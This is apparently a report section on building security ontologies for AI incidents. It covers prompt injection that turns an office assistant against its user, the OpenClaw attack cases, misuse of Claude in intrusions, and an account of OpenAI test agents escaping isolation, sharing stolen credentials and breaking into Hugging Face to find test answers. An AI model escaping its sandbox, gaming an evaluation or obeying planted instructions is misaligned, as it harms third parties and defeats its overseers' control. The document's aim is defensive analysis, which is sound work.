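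A definition of attack that leaves out intent can put blame on the wrong people. The employee whom the lock mistook for the director would appear in the records as an attacker, and a vendor could call every failure of its product an attack, suggesting that outsiders were responsible. Requiring intent gives the employee some protection, but it also lets the vendor respond to a real break-in by saying that nobody has proved it was an attack. An accusation of intent is also serious, and people tend to drop its qualifications as they repeat it. OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, first attributes the accusation to US agencies, but the next sentence of its AI-generated summary describes "industrial-scale theft" as a fact.

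A company can avoid most of these problems by calling each case an "incident" in the first report, recording intent later with the evidence for it, and accepting "unknown" as an answer. The guard would file all 200 cases on the day they happened. The company would relabel the 6 as attacks once somebody found the reason, and the 44 would stay visible as unexplained cases.

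## AI as the attacker and as the defender

ETSI's ontology gives AI three possible roles: target, threat agent and countermeasure. The threat agent role allows for an AI program that finds its own way into a network. Someone investigating that intrusion can't assume that any culprit is a person, as they could if a stranger had entered an office.

In ETSI's ontology, an AI system under attack is an ordinary asset. ETSI requires users to model an AI agent as a special kind of threat agent when it is "in adversarial mode", a phrase ETSI doesn't define. Like any threat agent, it enacts threats, but it also has a data model as an attribute and three methods: observe, react and learn. It gathers data on which attempts succeed and how the defender responds, processes the data, and uses the results in its next attempt.

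LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* describes a real example from a report by the security company TrendAI. When security systems detected a Russian-linked group's malicious software, the group's AI agents repeatedly rebuilt it until it got through. The agents observed when they noticed the detection and reacted when they changed the code. If they also recorded which changes worked and used that record against the next victim, they were learning.

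These methods distinguish an AI threat agent from a computer worm that tries the same trick everywhere, but not from a human burglar, who also watches, reacts and learns. A better reason to treat AI threat agents as a separate class is that software can do this faster and against more victims at once. ETSI sensibly adds that intelligence won't help the attacker if there is only one way to carry out an attack and the defender can block it.

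The defender's equivalent is the AI-enabled countermeasure, which can observe an attack and change the defence. At the office, it might be a program that detects a run of near matches at the camera and starts requiring badges as well. Because ETSI's method treats countermeasures as assets, this program can also be a target. ETSI cites research in which AI helped ransomware and phishing get past detectors, including ones based on AI.

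A defender doesn't always need AI to stop an AI attacker. Google has written detection rules for ARTEX, a framework in which several AI sub-agents plan and carry out an intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Attackers who use such frameworks currently trade stealth for speed, which makes them easier to detect, but Google expects them to become stealthier.

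### Three situations called an "AI attack"

A person can attack an AI system, as the thief with the printed glasses does, or use AI to attack. In ETSI's example of the second case, fraudsters used voice-mimicking software to persuade an energy company employee to transfer $240,000, and no AI system was harmed. An AI system can also attack without anyone telling it to.

ETSI's classes separate the thief from the other two cases, but they don't clearly separate the fraudster from the program that acts alone. ETSI uses "AI threat agent" and "AI-enabled threat agent" for the same class, and elsewhere calls AI a characteristic of the attacker. A fraudster who uses voice software is an AI-enabled person. If he is put in the same class as a program that breaks in on its own, the record won't show whether there is a person to arrest.

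Other catalogues also mix attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI. MITRE's ATLAS is about attacks on AI systems, but its entry *Generate Malicious Commands* covers attackers who get a language model to write their commands, whether or not the victim uses AI. The OECD's public monitor lists *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) as an AI incident because the hackers used AI to guide their attack.

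The Mexican case also shows how one situation can turn into another. The security company Dragos reports in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* that an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to break into the utility and 11 government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Smart Water Magazine, the attacker told Claude to map the utility's internal network. Claude identified one server as a gateway to systems close to the industrial controls, classified it as an important target and ran an automated password-guessing attack on it.

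A person chose the victim, but the model picked out the industrial controls as the most dangerous target there. Dragos says nobody had prompted it about them. The attempt to reach the controls failed. An analyst who records each step separately can show both the person's choice and the model's, while filing the whole intrusion under "person attacks with AI" leaves out the model's choice of target.

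### An assistant turned against its user

Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, can make an AI agent a victim and a tool at the same time. Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes a case study that MITRE added to ATLAS, in which a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, for a supplier's bank details. The assistant gives a fraudulent answer because an outsider, who needs no access to anyone's account, has manipulated what it reads.

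These statements describe such a case, with a telephone check added as a possible countermeasure:

| | Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | enacts | Payment fraud |
| 2 | Outsider | wrote | Hidden instructions |
| 3 | Assistant | read | Hidden instructions |
| 4 | Assistant | has | No barrier between data and instructions |
| 5 | Payment fraud | exploits | No barrier between data and instructions |
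| 6 | Outsider | uses | Assistant |
| 7 | Assistant | acts for | User |
| 8 | Payment fraud | may lead to | Payment to the wrong account |
| 9 | Telephone check | protects | Payment |

The assistant is a victim in statements 4 and 5 and an instrument in statement 6. Statement 7 identifies the assistant's principal, the person it is supposed to work for. ETSI's model has no relation for "uses" or "acts for", so an analyst has to add both.

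"Uses" describes this case better than classing the assistant as an AI threat agent, although ETSI's rule could be read as requiring that class because the assistant is doing something adverse. RDF would allow it, since a thing can belong to several classes. But a search for threat agents would then return the user's own assistant alongside the outsider, and somebody might remove the assistant without looking for the hidden instructions.

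Recording that the outsider "uses" the assistant also helps the owner work out how much harm an attack could do. MITRE's ATLAS entry *Local AI Agent* notes that whoever controls an agent's behaviour gains the agent's level of access. If the records also state what the assistant can reach, a program can trace the connections from the outsider, through the assistant, to every file and account at risk. The "uses" relation needs dates because an attacker may keep control for some time, for example by altering the agent's configuration, as another ATLAS entry, *AI Agent*, describes.

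### More likely, but no worse?

ETSI claims that an attacker's use of AI raises the likelihood of an attack but not its impact, which is "immutable irrespective of the mode of attack". This is true almost by definition if the attacker does the same thing to the same asset. For example, the energy company would also have lost $240,000 if a talented human mimic had carried out the same fraud.

The claim about likelihood has some support. Google's report found that attackers still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but could exploit them faster and at greater scale. Likelihood can also rise when an AI program can exploit a weakness that nobody could exploit before, which in ETSI's terms creates a new vulnerability.

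The claim about impact depends on whose losses one counts. Suppose there are 20,000 firms, and a fraudster phones 100 of them himself. If 2% of his calls succeed, he has 2 victims. With AI he can call all 20,000, and even if only 0.1% of the calls succeed, he has 20 victims. For a firm that doesn't know whether he will call, the chance of losing money rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, but the size of the loss stays the same, which is ETSI's point. For an insurer that covers all the firms, the total loss is ten times as large.

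The claim also fits poorly with ETSI's own risk method, which raises the impact score when attacks come in large numbers. ETSI also accepts that AI may make it harder to respond in time. If the owner of a database takes two hours to shut out an attacker, a thief copying 1,000 records an hour would take 2,000, while a program copying 50,000 an hour would take 100,000.

The claim remains true if copying 100,000 records counts as a different threat from copying 2,000, and attacking a water utility's controls counts as a different threat from stealing its files. But counting threats this way makes the claim less useful. An owner who takes it as a reason to keep her old impact scores could badly underestimate what an attacker with AI might reach.

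### Anthropic's map of misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides better evidence on people who attack with AI. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. The researchers summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

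Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, with 574 (69%) using it to develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a victim's network. The other attackers may also have done this, but without using Claude.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. ETSI's method, by contrast, multiplies likelihood by impact. The team chose addition so that a case without clear intent would still get attention. One such case is a beginner who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. If the three parts were 0, 30 and 30 (illustrative figures), adding them would give 60, while multiplying them would give zero.

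The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This fits ETSI's claim about likelihood but doesn't test it, because the score measures how concerning the use of a model is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The study has no comparison group of attackers without AI. It includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it knew in enough detail, and the team acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. The paper also says the number of such attackers is growing, but a rising share of high scores can't establish that.

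Another finding may be partly circular. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts, and the team calls such use the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But lateral movement is also one of the activities weighted most heavily in the score.

GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Its distinguishing feature was software that let Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next, and ATT&CK had no identifier for this. All 13,873 actions fit the catalogue, but this is weaker evidence of ATT&CK's coverage than it seems, because the researchers had searched the summaries for ATT&CK techniques.

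MITRE has since added AI to the catalogue. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in version 20, along with an entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the new techniques, both as ways of getting a victim's system to run something. Neither source describes an AI program that runs a whole intrusion, the gap Guru and colleagues wanted MITRE to fill.

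The catalogue also changes between versions, which makes the study harder to repeat. The largest group of actions was "defense evasion", which 84.4% of the accounts used. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 split it into two tactics, stealth and defense impairment. A researcher would have to sort those actions again before comparing one year with the next.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

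In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as AI agents with certain safeguards off to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributed much of what followed to a research model it had not intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

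There had been signs since May. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't reach the linked files it needed, so it tried to get online by breaking into a server that supplied software packages. Within days, agents were leaving one another notes on that server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after agents had gained administrator control of it, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

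The next day, agents found a new way to leave notes and began reaching the internet through a different flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tests. One found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. It discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

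OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. According to the same article, the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Neither OpenAI nor the employee describes a wish to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had analysed the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Their report focuses on how the agents worked together through the message board.

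OpenAI has also called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents could still have been trying to solve those tasks, as OpenAI has said, if they were pursuing a good test result while OpenAI wanted an accurate measure of their skill.

### Who was the threat agent?

One answer is the agents themselves. ETSI's definition of a threat agent doesn't require intent, and its model of a threat agent that observes, reacts and learns fits these agents unusually well. When OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another. OpenAI says that the agents that rebuilt the message board came from a model it had trained while the earlier board was in use, so some of the learning may have happened during OpenAI's training process. But no single program carried out the attack. Many agents shared credentials and methods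 through the message board, so an analyst would probably have to record them as a group.

OpenAI is another candidate for the threat agent, but that label would imply that it set out to break into Hugging Face, and the evidence suggests carelessness instead. OpenAI ran the test, switched off safeguards and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), failed to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in its monitoring and governance. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Naming OpenAI does have the advantage of identifying somebody who can prevent the next case.

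A third answer is that there was no threat agent, because nobody meant this to happen. Willison's phrase "accidental attack" suggests this. If an attack requires a deliberate act and a program can't intend anything, the break-in was only an incident. Yet the agents searched for credentials, shared them and used them for days to get a result, which makes them very different from low sun shining into a camera. Someone recording the incident can say that the agents worked towards a goal without deciding whether a program has intentions.

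The first answer seems best, provided that the record also connects the agents to OpenAI. The ontology doesn't need intent to name the threat agent, although a stricter definition of "attack" may need it to classify the event. It does need relations for who developed an AI system, who operated it and what the operator asked it to do. With these, an analyst can keep the different situations apart:

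| Situation | Threat agent | Role of the AI | What the AI's operator asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person attacks an AI system | The person | Asset | Ordinary work |
| A person attacks with AI | The person | Instrument | The attack |
| An outsider hijacks an assistant | The outsider | Asset and instrument | Ordinary work |
| An AI system attacks without being told to | The AI system | Threat agent | Something else |

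The last column also separates two events that ETSI's classes would treat alike. In July OpenAI had asked its agents to attack something, though not Hugging Face, while in May it had asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet. A company that looked only at the July event might decide to keep its safeguards on during hacking tests. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged that break-in as unsafe. But this policy would not have covered the May agent, because nobody was testing its ability to hack.

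## How experts and non-specialists can use one ontology

A record of who built an AI system, who operated it and what the operator asked for helps an investigation only if everyone who uses the record understands it the same way. Most of them will not be specialists in AI security. When the office lock lets in a stranger, a guard files the first report, an engineer who may never have studied attacks on models investigates, and an insurer decides what to pay.

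### What practitioners have understood

Most of the evidence on what engineers know about attacks on AI is several years old. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a machine-learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations (in some, one person did both jobs). In this Microsoft survey, few organisations thought they had the right tools, and only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none made things like cars or drones.

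Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. Many confused attacks on models with conventional cyberattacks. One participant read the word "backdoor" and described a malicious Python module, not a hidden response in a model. Another began with evasion and ended up talking about access keys. Participants often described a whole workflow, sometimes with several models, whereas researchers usually study a single model. This favours an ontology, which can link several models and datasets, over a list of attacks on "the model".

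For a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 practitioners. Of these, 24 said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of the 24 described a clear attack on machine learning, and two of those five doubted that it was deliberate. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify. In one of the five clear cases, which closely resembles the dishonest labeller in the lock example, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

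Practitioners can be unconcerned about attacks without being ignorant of them. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that they may worry little because outsiders get little access to their models. That explanation was fair for a model inside a factory, but it is weaker for an AI agent that reads email from strangers.

Newer studies are small or address different questions. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background tended to worry about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no significant difference. The lack of a significant difference means little with only 12 people, and one of the two tests behind it gave p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

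In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners at a small firm rated three methods for finding threats. Of the threats these methods raised, they found prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable to identify. All three methods scored lowest on socio-technical threats, which arise from how people and organisations use a system. The practitioners also asked for checklists and short training sessions.

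A shared ontology mostly helps people become aware of risks, which is only part of the problem. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, considers separately whether developers are aware of a risk, motivated to deal with it and able to do so.

### Records that specialists can link

A specialist needs stable identifiers, relations that software can follow, and links to existing records. Security teams have had much of this for ordinary software since 1999, when the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list began. CVE gives each publicly known flaw in a product its own number. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the general kinds of weakness behind such flaws, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is. If the old badge reader opened for any number with more than twelve digits, a CVE record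 would identify that fault in that product, a CWE entry would classify it as a failure to check input, and a CVSS score would help the owner decide how urgently to act.

Some AI flaws fit this system well. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of CVE-2023-25661, a flaw in the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. But they argue that the system suits attacks on models badly, for several reasons:

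- Almost any model that takes outside input is open to evasion, so a record stating that a particular lock can be fooled tells security teams little they didn't know.
- A programmer can usually correct a bug, while many weaknesses in models have no reliable fix.
- Investigators may be unable to prove whether bad data, a reused model or faulty code caused the behaviour.
- Companies often keep models and data secret, so other people can't reproduce the flaw.
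- Severity depends heavily on use. Confusing red with green matters far more in a car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

The last point is the weakest objection to CVSS, because users can already adjust a score to their own circumstances. The authors also go too far when they say that adapting existing methods is "doomed to fail". A poisoned version of the lock's model would fit a CVE record fairly well, because it is a particular product with a particular fault, and the vendor can replace it. Evasion fits much worse. It seems better to reserve CVE numbers for faults in an identifiable version, and to keep separate incident records of the methods that attackers use against models in general.

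*Mind the Gap* proposes something similar for the second kind of record. It recommends that reports concentrate on which weaknesses attackers exploit, because catalogues already list the weaknesses that exist. It also suggests that companies that can't share their models find the root cause and demonstrate it on a public model. For example, if a certain string of text made a private chatbot repeat its training data, other developers could try the same kind of string on their own models. This works only if the company has identified the cause correctly.

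Disclosure is harder. A researcher who finds a bug normally tells the vendor, waits for an agreed period and then publishes, by which time the vendor should have a patch. When no patch is possible, publishing is still dangerous after the wait. *Mind the Gap* suggests "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers can use them to harden the next version of a model. But a published batch also helps attackers against every model that hasn't been retrained. The paper also calls for an independent body to oversee reporting. ETSI's EN 304 223 already requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. For flaws that developers can't repair, it requires contingency plans and warnings to the people who run and use the system.

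Specialists also exchange threat intelligence, including indicators of compromise, which are traces that an attack leaves behind. A typical indicator is the checksum of a malicious file. Krawczyk and colleagues propose extending these indicators to datasets, models and other AI artifacts, and discuss how to measure the similarity between a known indicator and a new artifact. Similarity matters because an exact match is easy to avoid. An attacker who changes one word of a malicious prompt changes its checksum, but a language model may still respond the same way.

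Existing records are an unreliable basis for a shared ontology. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the public site of the AI Vulnerability Database. One report describes a model that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. This is a real defect, but no attacker was involved, so software that imported every entry as a threat would raise a false alarm. The much larger AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. It has optional fields for the attacker's intent and the type of failure, but contributors fill them in inconsistently.

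Links between collections are patchy too. *Mind the Gap* compared nine databases in June 2025, which ranged from 31 to more than 4,500 entries. Seven were machine-readable, but only four linked to CVE or to the US vulnerability database that builds on it.

### Four OpenClaw cases

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks on its user's computer without constant supervision. A short MITRE (2026) investigation of four cases involving OpenClaw, published in February, shows what a specialist gains from mapping events to a catalogue.

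| ATLAS case | What the researchers did | CVE number given |
|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | Found hundreds of control panels open to the internet, read stored passwords and keys, and took over the agent's container through its chat window | None |
| AML.CS0049 | Hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download, which could then run any code on their computers | None |
| AML.CS0050 | Made a link that, after one click, changed the agent's settings and ran commands on the computer itself | CVE-2026-25253 |
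| AML.CS0051 | Hid instructions in a web page that imitated OpenClaw's control markers and planted lasting orders in the agent | None |

The case with a CVE number most resembles an ordinary software bug, and MITRE links it to particular versions of OpenClaw. In the first case, owners had left their control panels exposed. The second and fourth depended on an agent that followed instructions in text from strangers. This fits the view that CVE works best for faults in an identifiable version, but four cases can't establish it. The other three may also have CVE numbers that MITRE didn't mention.

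MITRE's mapping also shows why relations are useful. Its table lists the same weakness, that an agent can execute instructions injected through outside content, for "prompt smuggling", "drive-by compromise" and prompt injection, so anyone counting rows would count it three times. An ontology would have one entry for the weakness, linked to all three techniques, so a developer who fixed it could see everything the fix affected. MITRE also drew a graph of the attack paths, which shows which techniques recur. It listed countermeasures for three techniques, including escaping from the agent's container, as still under investigation, which is more useful to an owner than a blank space.

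All four cases in the mapping were discoveries or demonstrations by researchers, so the mapping doesn't show what criminals do. A technique may appear in several cases only because researchers like to test it. But MITRE calls the cases incidents, and Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team identified techniques "that adversaries rely on". A field for "who did this, and with whose permission" would have prevented this confusion between researchers and adversaries. MITRE also describes seven new techniques as "unique to OpenClaw", then says that people have demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. MITRE probably means that the seven were new to the catalogue.

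### Few terms and familiar roles

A building manager needs to know whether her door is safe, what to do tonight and whom to call. She doesn't need 16 tactics or an identifier for each kind of poisoning. The NIST taxonomy has a glossary for non-expert readers that defines poisoning, but she can't use it to find out whether her lock was trained on poisoned photographs.

She also needs to recognise her own role. ETSI EN 304 223 defines five roles, including developers, who create or adapt an AI system; system operators, who deploy or maintain it; data custodians, who control who may use the data and look after its integrity; and end-users, the employees and consumers who use the system. For the lock, the vendor is the developer, the building's owner is the system operator and the employees are end-users. The vendor is also the data custodian for the training photographs, and the owner for the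 staff photographs. These roles are easier for a manager to apply than the classes of a threat ontology because they correspond to jobs and contracts.

The fifth role, "affected entities", is confusing. ETSI defines it as people and technologies "that are not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. ETSI may have meant people who are affected without using the system. On a literal reading, a visitor whom the lock wrongly keeps out has no role, because she is directly affected by the system but does not use it as an employee or consumer.

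ETSI requires organisations to include AI security in their security training and tailor it to each person's role. Developers must learn secure coding and design for AI, and all staff must keep up with the latest AI threats. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the system operator, who must tell end-users. Operators must also give end-users accessible guidance that covers the system's limitations and the ways it could fail.

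To meet these duties, someone has to explain the standard in plain language, because ETSI addresses it "solely to professionals" with enough experience to interpret it. The standard gives no example of a warning for end-users. An organisation could satisfy its wording by emailing everyone a bulletin about "model inversion", even if few of them understood it.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) instead argues that the systems have become too complex for typical developers and users, and that researchers should supply ready-made protection, such as isolated environments that a developer can add with a simple command. This would help a software developer more than the guard, who would still have to notice that something is wrong and describe it.

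### One attack, told three times

Suppose that in March a worker at the labelling firm puts the same name on 300 photographs of different people, all in red-framed glasses. The lock's model learns to treat anyone in such glasses as the same person. One employee wears a similar pair in her staff photograph, so in October the worker's accomplice opens the door by wearing red glasses. The table records the case, with a plain question for each entry.

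| No. | Class or attribute | Plain question | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat agent | Who did it? | A worker at the labelling firm, with an accomplice |
| 2 | Threat | What did they do? | Gave one name to photographs of 300 people in red glasses |
| 3 | Asset | What did they tamper with? | The March photographs, and through them models A and B, now in 60 buildings |
| 4 | Weakness | What made it possible? | Nobody checked the labels |
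| 5 | Incident | What happened? | On 14 October the door opened to a stranger, who took four laptops |
| 6 | Countermeasure | What protects us now? | A badge as well as a face, since 15 October |
| 7 | Intent | Did they mean to? | Yes, according to messages between the two |

A security analyst could receive this account:

> A labeller used unchecked labels to carry out a targeted poisoning attack, with red-framed glasses as the trigger. Models A and B were trained on the affected photographs. The next steps are to withdraw both models, return to a version from before March, and test that version with pictures of different people in red-framed glasses. The camera's pictures from 14 October should be kept.

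The building manager could receive this one:

> Before we installed the lock, someone trained its software to mistake people in red glasses for a member of our staff, and on 14 October it let in a thief. The camera and bolt are working, so the maintenance contractor can't fix this. Until the vendor replaces the software, everyone will need a badge to get in.

And the insurer could receive this one:

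> On 14 October a man entered the office without permission and took four laptops. He did not force the door. In March a worker at one of the lock vendor's suppliers had deliberately tampered with the data behind the lock's software. Sixty buildings use the same software. This owner has required badges since 15 October.

The accounts differ because the readers have different decisions to make. The analyst has to find a clean model, so she needs to know the trigger. The insurer can do little with the trigger, but the gap between March and October may matter if the policy began in between. The 60 buildings matter if it insures several of them. The manager could protect the office without knowing either fact.

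Every factual statement in the three accounts should follow from an entry or from another linked record, such as the vendor's list of model versions. An editor can check this line by line. If the insurer's account called the event a malfunction, entry 7 would contradict it. If investigators later found that the messages were forged, they would change entry 7 and could find each account that relied on it.

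### A hospital scanner and a bank's fraud filter

The same classes work in other fields, such as medicine, where software looks for tumours in scans, and banking, where a filter blocks suspicious payments. But the entries change, and some of the changes affect what people should do.

| | Office lock | Hospital scanner | Bank's fraud filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat agent | Worker at the labelling firm | Worker at a firm that marks tumours on scans | Fraudster with several accounts |
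| Threat | Puts one name on many people | Marks certain tumours as healthy tissue | Makes many small payments that nobody disputes, so that the filter learns to trust the pattern |
| Weakness | Unchecked labels | Unchecked labels | The bank treats undisputed payments as honest ones |
| Incident | Door opens to a stranger | Software misses a tumour | Filter allows a large theft |
| Who suffers | The company | The patient | The customer or the bank |
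| When somebody may notice | The next morning | Months or years later | When the customer checks her account |
| Protection meanwhile | Badges | A doctor reads every scan without the software | Staff check large payments by hand |

The hospital's case looks most like the lock's, because a labeller exploits the same weakness. A motive is harder to find. One healthcare participant in the study by Bieringer and colleagues couldn't see what anyone would gain from fooling the company's model. But the labellers in Grosse and colleagues' survey who feared automation had a motive even if they couldn't profit from the model's mistakes. The hospital can't wait for proof of intent, because a patient with a missed tumour needs the same treatment whether the labeller was malicious or tired. Its first task is to find every scan the software has read since it learned from the bad labels.

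ETSI's fifth role needs a better definition. Its literal wording covers the radiologist as the end-user but leaves out the patient, who is directly affected without using the system and has the most to lose.

In the bank's case, the attacker supplies training data just by being a customer, so he doesn't need a job at a supplier. The filter may also keep learning from recent payments, including some that it allowed, so an investigator has no fixed set to withdraw like the March photographs. The bank's records would need to include dated versions of the model, each with a "learned from" relation to the payments of a certain period.

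Plain warnings can also help attackers. Once badges are compulsory, a manager can safely tell employees that red glasses fool the lock. But if a bank tells every customer which pattern of payments its filter trusts, fraudsters will learn it too. The bank can instead warn customers to check their accounts and share the pattern only with its analysts. This is easier if each entry in the record has a label showing who may read it.

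### How to test an ontology

Ontology engineers often begin with competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. For these three systems they could include:

- Which models learned from this dataset, directly or through another model?
- Which doors can a single camera open?
- Whom must the operator warn, and has it done so?
- Did anyone intend the result, and what is the evidence?

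An ontology passes if a program or a person can find the answer in the records without guessing. ETSI's core model fails on the first question because it has no "learned from" relation.

A separate test measures how well the ontology covers real incidents. Testers take incidents that the ontology's designers didn't use, try to record each one, and count the facts that the ontology can't represent. In the first OpenClaw case, for example, ETSI's core model could record the exposed control panel and the stolen keys, but not the order in which the researcher exploited them. Adding a class called "other" would raise coverage to 100% without making the ontology any better. The result also depends on how detailed the incident reports are. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, nine of the 24 people who reported a circumvention gave too little detail for any ontology to classify it.

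The third test is whether two people who read the same report choose the same entries. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, since they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the two people agreed, and *pₑ* is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Suppose an analyst and a building manager each sort 100 incidents into "attack" and "not an attack". Each calls half of them attacks, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would say "attack" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and "not an attack" in another 25%, so *pₑ* is 0.5:

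κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

They achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose instead that each calls only 10 of the 100 incidents attacks, and that they again agree on 80. Chance agreement is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. All 80 agreements are on incidents that neither person called an attack, so the 80% figure would have hidden the fact that they didn't agree on a single attack.

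Grosse and colleagues report kappa values from 0.53 to 0.79 for two researchers who coded practitioners' written reasons for finding an attack relevant or irrelevant. Bieringer and colleagues report 0.71 for interviews and 0.85 for drawings. Both pairs of coders used categories that they had developed from the same material and discussed with each other. Trained researchers can therefore code such answers fairly consistently, but these studies did not test whether a guard and an analyst would choose the same entry in ATLAS or in ETSI's ontology.

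The 2026 study of three threat-modelling methods comes closer, because practitioners used the methods and rated how well each one found relevant threats. But the ratings only record opinions of the methods, so two practitioners could both give a method top marks and still classify the same threat differently. A direct test would take little work compared with writing a standard. A standards body could give 100 incident reports to ten analysts and ten managers, calculate kappa for pairs within each group and across the groups, and publish the entries with the most disagreement. High agreement would not prove that the entries were right, since everyone might follow the same bad instruction.

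### What plain language leaves out

The strongest argument against plain language is that it removes distinctions a repair depends on. "Someone stole the model" could mean that a thief copied the file, or that he sent thousands of queries and trained a copy on the answers. *Mind the Gap* notes that practitioners tend not to separate the two, because the damage is the same. But the owner should change her passwords if the file was copied and limit queries if the thief used the answers, so an expert who had only the plain sentence couldn't tell her which to do. Similarly, in the manager's account of the red glasses, "taught the lock a mistake" leaves open whether somebody altered the data or the model itself.

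This is a good reason not to store the plain account as the only record, but a weaker reason not to write one, because readers who need the detail can find it in the entries. Technical terms also aren't always more precise in practice. "Backdoor" has an exact meaning in research on poisoning, but the engineer took it to mean a malicious Python module. A plain description of a hidden response to a certain pair of glasses would probably have helped him more.

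Records are harder to keep precise when non-specialists write them. A guard who has to choose between "evasion", "poisoning" and "malfunction" will probably choose "malfunction", and the security team may never see the report. But she can accurately report that a man in red glasses came in at 7:40 pm, that she didn't recognise him and that the screen showed a colleague's name. Her form should therefore ask for observations and leave the classification blank for an analyst to fill in later.

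Contracts, such as insurance policies, should cite a dated version of the formal entry, with the plain sentence beside it as an explanation and a clause stating which of the two prevails. If a policy only promises to pay when someone "tricks the lock", the insurer and the customer may dispute whether a poisoned photograph is a trick. Keeping both versions up to date costs money, and if nobody revises the plain sentence, it can become wrong while the formal entry stays correct. For a small firm with one lock, a page of plain questions and the vendor's telephone number may be enough.
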